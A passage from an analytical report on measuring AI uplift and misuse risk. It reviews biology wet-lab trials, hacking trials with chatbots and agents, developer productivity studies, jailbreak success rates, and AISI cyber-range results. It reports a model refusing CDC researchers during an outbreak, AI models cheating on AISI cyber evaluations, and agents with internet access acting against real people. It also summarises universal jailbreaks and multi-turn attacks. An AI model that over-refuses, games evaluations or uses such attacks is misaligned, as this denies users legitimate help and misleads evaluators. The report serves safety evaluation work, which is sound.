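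The later ratio is about 1.7, but this doesn't mean the newer model helped less. With an internet-only score of 0.37, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 2.7. Comparing the models would require the same task and grading.

A grade for a written plan also leaves out much of what decides whether an experiment works. The plan's author may be unable to carry it out, get what it requires or notice when something has gone wrong. With partial marks, a plan can earn most of the points despite a mistake that would make the whole experiment fail. But people in a laboratory can learn from a failed attempt and try again, which a single written plan doesn't allow. A written score could therefore overstate or understate what someone would achieve.

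The problem is probably less serious for experts than for novices. A working virologist already has the practical skills, so a better plan is more likely to lead to a better experiment. That makes the expert results harder to dismiss, but none of the expert trials included laboratory work.

### Why novices gained so little at the bench

Low statistical power explains part of the difference between the results at the computer and at the bench, but probably not most of it. Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16, while the odds ratios for Active Site's five tasks were between about 0.8 and 1.8. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success on its main outcome, so it would have had a better chance of detecting a quadrupling. The trial had too few successes to confirm a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected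 one as large as the benefit at the computer.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Some of the participants' reports fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI also became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

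Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They contend that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so nobody should rely on inexperience for security. As evidence that these skills are attainable, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year.

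Those numbers show that basic laboratory skills are common. They are weaker evidence of how fast a lone beginner would learn them, because most of those students had teachers. The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point, and it partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells to the required standard within eight weeks, without a teacher or instructions. But only about one in eight produced the harmless virus, so the later tasks were still hard for most people.

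The pattern across tasks also counts against tacit knowledge as the whole explanation. AI seemed to help most clearly with growing cells, which depends heavily on technique and on judging cell health by eye. It gave no advantage in assembling DNA, which began with a choice people could work out entirely on a computer. If missing manual skill had been the main obstacle, AI should have helped more with assembling DNA than with growing cells.

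Another possibility is that participants used the models badly. They averaged 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model work out what went wrong. In the computer-based trial, models did better alone than with novices, which also suggests that novices used them badly. Righetti notes that many users may be slow to learn, and that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

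Active Site's own data give this explanation only limited support. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who uploaded more pictures. But these comparisons were not randomised, and someone whose experiment keeps failing has more reason to ask for help, which could hide a benefit from heavier use. The estimate for heavier use was also imprecise, with an odds ratio of 1.39 and an interval from 0.71 to 2.73.

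### The wrong-advice explanation

The models may also have given people wrong answers. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often did so on the DNA task. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but got the correct ones at about the same rate.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND examined the trial more closely. They read the participants' conversations with the models and used the trial's records to reconstruct what each person did. They concentrated on the choice of inputs for the DNA task, because a model with enough information should have been able to choose them correctly.

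The original analysis made this choice look easy. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the trial's records listed 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded, so it seemed that the other 44 had chosen correctly and then failed at the hands-on work, as people short of practical skill would.

But the original analysis counted a request as correct if it included the right inputs, even when the person had asked for several others as well. Rodriguez and colleagues used the laboratory notebooks to recode each person by what they had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong inputs, including the 4 whose requests the original analysis had counted as wrong. Another 4 had used the right inputs but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on step, down from 56 in the original analysis.

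Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The new figures also give a clearer picture of the 65 people with AI who did not complete the task:

| Where people with AI stopped | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong inputs or method | 31 |
| Used the right inputs and method, but failed | 17 |

On this count, wrong choices stopped nearly twice as many people as the hands-on work did. The hands-on work was still hard, as most of the 29 who had everything right failed. Those 29 may have been more careful or more able than the other 31, who might therefore have done worse than 41% even with the right inputs. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how many of the 31 would have failed anyway, and describe 41% as the most the success rate could be.

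The recoding also can't show how much better the AI group would have done than the internet group if the advice had been right, because the internet group had to make the same choice without a model. But it weakens the conclusion many people drew from the trial, that novices' lack of hands-on skill would keep them from benefiting however good the models became. A model that makes fewer mistakes could remove one of the main obstacles even if novices' hands-on skill stayed the same.

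### What newer models change

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models were also much less reliable when the question was badly written, so a beginner's vague question was more likely to get wrong advice from them. If a newer model can answer the same vague question correctly, users need less skill to benefit from it. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find larger uplift.

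Scores on other tests had also risen. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they exceeded every human expert score on its question-and-answer tests. Their results on longer tasks that required using tools were strong but less conclusive. Active Site's participants had used models that already outscored experts on similar questions, so the question-and-answer results alone are a weak reason to expect more success in the laboratory. The corrected mistakes are a stronger reason, because they concern a choice that stopped people in the trial.

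Newer models still make many other mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tested whether models can plan complete DNA-assembly experiments. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable procedure on only 27% of attempts. The models seldom lacked basic knowledge; more often they came close but missed a problem that an experienced biologist would routinely have checked for.

This is compatible with the reanalysis, which looked at one choice within one task, while the benchmark requires a whole plan to be right. The benchmark results also suggest that beginners would still struggle to choose among the model's answers. GPT-6 Astra produced at least one acceptable answer on 36 of the 50 procedure-writing tasks when given ten attempts at each. An experienced biologist might be able to pick out the good answer, but a novice might have to test them in the laboratory.

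## Trials of AI help in hacking and software work

A trial of AI help in hacking or programming can measure how well people use an AI adviser and still miss what the AI can do by itself. A beginner in a laboratory may wait days to learn that a model's advice was wrong, but at a computer the result often comes within seconds. An AI agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it run commands and react to the results, can sometimes use this feedback to retry failed attempts without a person's help.

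### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial with 157 people, from novices to technically trained users. Half could use 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone attempted simulated attacks from three exercises, each covering an attack from first step to last.

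Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI.

A real gain of 18 points would matter, but the trial was probably too small to confirm one. If half the participants were novices and 20% of the novices without AI finished, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 29 points. The harder exercises, like Active Site's core tasks, were too difficult to reveal a modest benefit.

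AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each exercise, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. The models seem to have given people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than they improved the work throughout. This could matter even if few people finish, because someone who gets past the first obstacle may keep trying. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

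Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though again neither result was statistically significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed, so they don't compare randomly assigned groups. If AI helped some slower people finish at all, their times would make the speedup look smaller than it was.

The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people (about a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-up messages. People using a model without safeguards might have done better, but refusals alone are unlikely to explain why almost nobody finished the harder exercises.

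### The same exercises with agents

A month after publishing the trial, RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the same exercises using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every exercise in under an hour, while people in the trial had eight hours for the harder ones. The whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no real knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

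The figures may slightly overstate the models' speed and understate their cost, because in at least one case a model found and used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. But even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be trivial for most would-be attackers.

The title of the re-test goes further than the experiment did. The experiment included no novices and no new human comparison group, so the claim that novices could do the same is inferred from how simple the prompts were. The inference is fairly good, though a novice would still have to install the agent, which a chatbot can help with, and notice when it was stuck.

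A larger gap is that nobody was defending the targets. On a real network, security staff or their software might detect and stop an attack, and Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be strengthening defenders as well. They conclude that exercises with passive targets may be close to saturation and that future tests need active defenders, which will make the tests much more complex and expensive. The re-test is good evidence that unskilled people can attack unpatched, unmonitored systems with an agent's help, but weak evidence about well-defended systems.

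The re-test rules out one explanation of the earlier null result, that the harder exercises required human expertise that AI could not replace. It doesn't overturn that result, which concerned people working with 2025 chatbots. It also can't show why the outcome changed so much, because RAND changed the models, the tools around them and the role of the human at the same time.

### Human teams and agents with the same models

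In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied a 24-hour university "capture the flag" contest, in which teams prove they have solved a hacking challenge by finding a hidden piece of text. The contest had 17 new challenges. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant running three Claude models. Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to four autonomous agents, each running the same three models.

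The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and used less than $100 of computing. Tang and colleagues concluded that the people often limited the assisted teams more than the models' reasoning did.

In the chat records, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask the assistant to solve it. When the assistant suggested a command, contestants typically ran it and reported the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. They were mostly passing commands and results between the model and the computer, which an agent does faster without a person.

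Skill with AI seemed to make a large difference. Contestants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their attempts at a task, compared with 27% for those with less. Contestants new to AI also accounted for 91% of the errors caused by safeguards, sometimes because they worded a harmless contest question in a way that looked like a real crime. RAND's participants may have lost time to refusals for similar reasons. These comparisons are not randomised, so people with AI experience may have been better at the challenges even without AI.

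The contest is also an imperfect comparison of people with agents. More than half of the contestants were outside the study, so the scoreboard includes teams that didn't use the assistant. The agents could make up to three attempts at each challenge, and the second-place score came from the best of 12 combinations of agent and model. With the weakest model, the same agent scored only 1,100. Removing the human helps only when the model is capable enough to work alone, and the best human team still beat every agent.

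### What uplift means when the agent does the work

Suppose a person working alone succeeds at a task with probability $h$, an agent working alone succeeds with probability $m$, and the two together succeed with probability $b$. A human-uplift trial measures

$$\text{uplift} = b - h$$

With a chatbot, $b$ depends on both the person and the model. But a person using a capable agent may do little more than start it, and then $b$ is close to $m$ and uplift is close to $m - h$.

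If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, a novice who would succeed 5% of the time alone gets an uplift of 90 percentage points, and a specialist who would succeed 60% of the time alone gets 35. The novice's uplift is larger only because the novice started lower, since both now succeed equally often. The trial therefore measures the agent's success rate, $m$, and how well people do without the agent. Testing the agent alone would measure $m$ faster and more cheaply, and researchers already do this when they estimate time horizons for hacking.

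The person can also make the result worse than the model's own, so that $b$ is below $m$. Novices in the computer-based biology trial often did worse than the models they were using. When that happens, a small uplift doesn't limit what the same person could achieve by handing the whole task to the model, and a null result from a chatbot trial is weak evidence that agents are safe.

Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a contest, described in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, in which teams could guide a model themselves, let an agent work alone or combine the two. They required full records of each solution, because a correct answer doesn't show whether it came from the model, the person or the way they divided the work. Agents and combined approaches completed more of the challenges that needed repeated testing. But teams chose their own approach, and the 2025 contest gave bonus points for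 using agents, so more capable or ambitious teams may have chosen agents.

If $m$ is high, skill no longer limits how many people can do the technical work. The danger would then depend more on access to the agent, its refusals, people's willingness to attack and the strength of the defences.

### The Hack The Box competition

The largest numbers for AI help in hacking come from a competition that did not randomly assign teams to use AI. In November 2025, the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box ran a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high as the human-only teams'. Of the AI teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams.

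Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, but teams registered as either AI teams or human-only teams. Setting up an agent for a contest takes some technical skill and commitment, while the human-only group may have included more casual entrants who looked at one challenge and left. The 3.2 figure reflects these differences as well as whatever the AI contributed.

The figures fit that suspicion. Of the human-only teams, 54% solved nothing, compared with about 28% of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. The AI advantage also shrinks to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams, and the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box interprets the pattern as AI helping weaker teams most. That may be true, but a large number of casual human-only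 teams would produce much the same pattern.

Hack The Box's averaging method adds to the problem. It calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives rarely solved challenges as much weight as popular ones. If 2 of the 120 AI teams and 4 of the 958 human-only teams solved a challenge, that challenge would contribute a ratio of about 4 based on only six teams.

The sources also disagree on whether AI teams were faster. The company's briefing reports that they were 43% faster among all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. Different averages might explain the disagreement, but the 43% figure needs more explanation before anyone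 relies on it.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

METR's trials of software developers avoided self-selection of this kind by randomising the tasks. For the first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks their projects needed, such as fixing bugs and adding features. A simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI, so each developer worked under both conditions.

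The developers expected AI to cut the time a job took by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut the time by 20%. AI had actually increased the time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts were further off, predicting average cuts of 38% or 39%.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, with high standards and many unwritten conventions that the models of the time did not follow. Becker and colleagues tested 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, but warned that the trial was too small to give confidence in any one of them.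 They thought AI could well speed up people working on small or unfamiliar projects.

The slowdown is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between what they believed and what happened remains more relevant. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR saw reasons to doubt that the gain was that large, and the trial is one good reason to be cautious about any self-reported figure.

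METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported results pointing the other way:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
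| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with a small slowdown. The trials are also weaker evidence of change over time than the shift from 19% longer to 18% shorter suggests, because only 10 of the original 16 developers came back.

The worse problem is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. AI is likely to help most with the missing developers and tasks, so the trial probably understates the benefit. METR (2026) judged that developers were likely gaining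 more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they did something else while an agent worked on it. The agent might have run for an hour while the developer spent five minutes on the task, so a trial's results could differ greatly depending on whether it counted elapsed time or the developer's time.

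METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and they spent eight hours making the same model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design removes developers' reason to stay away or hold back tasks, but it measures only the gain from one model to a newer one, and the trial was a pilot with a single task.

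### From developers' speed to the speed of AI research

Developer productivity is a direct measure of one danger, that AI could speed up AI research until new capabilities arrive faster than people can make them safe. Staff at AI companies would cause this by doing their ordinary jobs, so researchers can observe the work itself and don't need a harmless substitute, someone playing a criminal, or an attack that succeeds. Mogensen and Stockton's interview summary in *Beyond benchmarks* quotes Ajeya Cotra calling observed productivity "the ultimate real-world measure". When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, one of its main questions was whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic.

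METR's two developer trials are still some distance from that question. Their participants were not AI researchers, and programming is only part of research. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

If programming were half of the work in research and AI made it twice as fast, research would go about 1.3 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the speed of research. The rest of the work includes deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to run, so until AI speeds up those parts too, programming could get much faster while research speeds up only modestly.

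People also change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they choose with AI, and uplift in the total value of their work. The gain in value lies between the other two. For example, a researcher might use an agent to spend ten minutes building an elaborate chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. That is a 60-fold speed-up, but the researcher would never have made the chart without AI, and it may add very little to the research. METR (2026) discusses a calculation in which tasks took 80% less time with Claude but the implied gain in output was only about 17%, which METR thought was probably still too high.

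Measuring the pace of research inside a company avoids adding up these separate gains. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

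The twofold estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also shares the weaknesses of proxy scales. Although METR was studying real research at a company, it judged the pace of that research largely by how fast the resulting models' benchmark scores rose.

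## Success rates in red-team tests

Red-team tests need no volunteers or comparison group, so evaluators can repeat them on each new model. The meaning of a high success rate depends on the kind of test. In a safeguard test, where testers try to get forbidden help from a protected model, it suggests that the safeguards are weak. A high rate suggests that the model is capable when the test has an AI system attack a simulated target.

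### Cisco's 88%

Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that researchers at the networking company Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges. The headline added that attack success rates had reached 88%, which reads as a rate for biological questions.

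Cisco's own research doesn't support that reading. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on a broad mix of forbidden content, and the worst result, 88%, came from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. The categories ranged from murder to branded content, and most had only five attacks per model. Five attacks can only give rates in multiples of 20%, which is too coarse to measure any one model's biological rate dependably.

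Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 attacks across all the models in longer conversations, where the attacker could react to the model's replies.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, attacks in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
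| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Most models did worse in conversations, some much worse, so a low attack success rate on single prompts is little reassurance. The Nova result is odd because extra chances shouldn't make an attacker less successful at the same request. The two tests probably also differed in their content or in how they counted successes.

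Conley and Chang tested the underlying models without the filters and instructions that companies add, and deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed. None of these figures is therefore a success rate for a finished product.

### Attempts, testers and judges

The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of success on each attempt. At Claude Opus 4.5's single-prompt rate of 2.19%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 32 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a person with one particular aim gains nothing from a success on an unrelated request. Even so, a 2% rate may not stop a patient attacker.

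A success rate also depends on whether it counts attacks or conversations. Cisco ran 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, an average of 4.8 in each, and published the share of attacks that succeeded. For GPT-5.4, that share was 25%. If the attacks were independent, about three-quarters of its conversations would have contained at least one success. If the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, the proportion of conversations with a success could be as low as a quarter.

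The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead reports how much work it takes to bypass a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a way past the older model's biological safeguards and more than 7 hours for the newer model's, roughly a 40-fold increase. Both attacks were "universal jailbreaks", which work across many forbidden requests. They worked about equally well once found, so a success rate measured afterwards would not have shown the improvement.

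Two models are weak evidence of a trend, though, and the gap between them depended on what attackers already knew. The expert broke the older model with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the newer one. If someone published that attack, others could break the newer model in minutes instead of 7 hours until the company fixed the problem. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop such an attack, but a novice may only need to copy one. In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes hours of expert work a less reliable measure of how hard a system is to break.

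The improvement was also uneven. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent systems, and defences were often much weaker outside biology.

Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. Cisco's labels record whether an attack met its objective under the company's own definition. Conley and Chang did not recheck the labels, and they don't report the mix of human and automated judging or how often judges agreed. They warn against treating the rate as an "absolute ground-truth harm rate". AISI similarly warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

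The Active Site trial shows how large the gap can be between complying with a forbidden request and answering it correctly. A judge who checked only for compliance would count an answer as a successful attack even if it was as wrong as those on the trial's DNA task.

A low success rate can also result from a model refusing too many legitimate requests. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score on a safeguard test but be useless to people who fight epidemics, so reports should give the rate of wrongful refusals alongside the success rate.

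### Why access and danger can move in opposite directions

A safeguard test measures how easily people can get at a model's abilities, whatever those abilities are. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in the company's own test, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the success rate of these requests fell from 41% to 8.5%.

Astra's hacking ability rose at the same time. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, but after preliminary tests it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra. A model can reach "Critical" by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

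Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of the older model's answers and 50% of the newer model's were good enough to make an attack work. Out of 1,000 forbidden requests, the older model would give useful help with about 20 and the newer one with more than 40, even though attackers got past the newer model's refusals only a fifth as often. Whether the danger rose depends on the quality of the answers, which the refusal figures don't measure.

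Greater capability doesn't seem to bring stronger safeguards either. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. Proxy scales and safeguard tests therefore can't substitute for each other.

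Safeguard tests lose relevance when people can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Users can then cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it doesn't control. A test of the developer's hosted version might still show a low success rate, but an attacker has no reason to use that version.

The same applies indirectly to closed models once a downloadable model matches them. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, even perfect safeguards on the best closed model would delay general access to its level of hacking ability by only about half a year. That delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to fix their systems.

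### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must carry out a long series of steps. AISI's December 2025 report still described models as struggling with these exercises. On one nine-stage range, success rates were low on the second and third stages.

By April 2026 a model had finished an entire range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview did not finish "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

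AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave new results a month later, and a harder range called "Zero Energy" followed in December.

| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
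| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and chance could easily explain the rise from three successes to six. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

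The rates also depend on how much computation AISI allows. It limited each run to 100 million tokens, and models were still making progress at the limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. Some successes may be less impressive than they look, because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model completed a task as well as whether it did.

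### What a range without defenders leaves out

AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The Last Ones had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

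Success rates on an undefended range can greatly overstate success on a real network, because an attack with many steps gives defenders many chances to detect it. Suppose a model always finishes a 32-step range with no defenders. On a real network where each step carries a 5% chance that defenders notice the model and remove it, it would finish only about 19% of the time ($0.95^{32}$). With a 1% chance per step, it would finish about 72% of the time.

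Some evidence suggests that models are improving more slowly at staying hidden than at carrying out attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular still concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

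A test on an undefended range, like RAND's exercises, is still informative about organisations with weak defences and no monitoring. But the success rate can't show how many such organisations there are, or how many people would attack them.

### The ranges are saturating too

Evaluators adopted ranges partly because simpler hacking tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, says its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. AISI's own set of short hacking tasks had become similarly easy by May. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI had capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

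With the cap, AISI can still compare models with one another, but the time horizons understate what someone with a normal budget could get from them. Measuring danger requires an estimate of that higher capability.

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models, and it built harder ones with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). This removes the common objection that in simulated attacks the model is only solving a puzzle designed to be solvable.

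Both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved the test in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching.

Even allowing for the head start, this was a large advance in eight months. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agency urged them to revisit their risk assessments. That advice is sensible even though nobody knows how often the same model would beat a live security team, because an attacker has very little to lose by trying.

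GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and the next OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, always did. The test's completion rate can no longer show whether a later model is more dangerous than GPT-6.2 Astra. Counting the steps a model completes gives more warning than counting finished runs, as Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps did, but that count also stops rising once every run reaches the end.

The obvious next step is to add human or software defenders, and AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. The results will then depend on the defenders' skill, as Sperisen and colleagues point out. A 30% success rate against a good security team might mean more danger than 60% against a poor one, so evaluators would have to keep the defence the same from test to test to see a trend. But real defenders also get better AI over time, so a test team kept at its 2026 standard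 would gradually become unrealistic.

More realistic tests can also be more dangerous to run. AISI gave agents internet access in its highest-risk cyber evaluations because real attackers would have it. It paused these evaluations in 2026 after agents with that access acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes resuming most of them with tighter limits on internet access.

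## Misuse and harm observed in the world

Records of real misuse can partly show how many people would try an attack and how often they would succeed, which simulated attacks can't show. Most published records come from AI companies, which search their own users' activity, and from security firms, which investigate break-ins.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. From all those banned that year, the team chose accounts it knew enough about to list the attackers' techniques using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, so the 832 are not a random sample.

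The team then gave each account a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts:

| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | The user's intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface was |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

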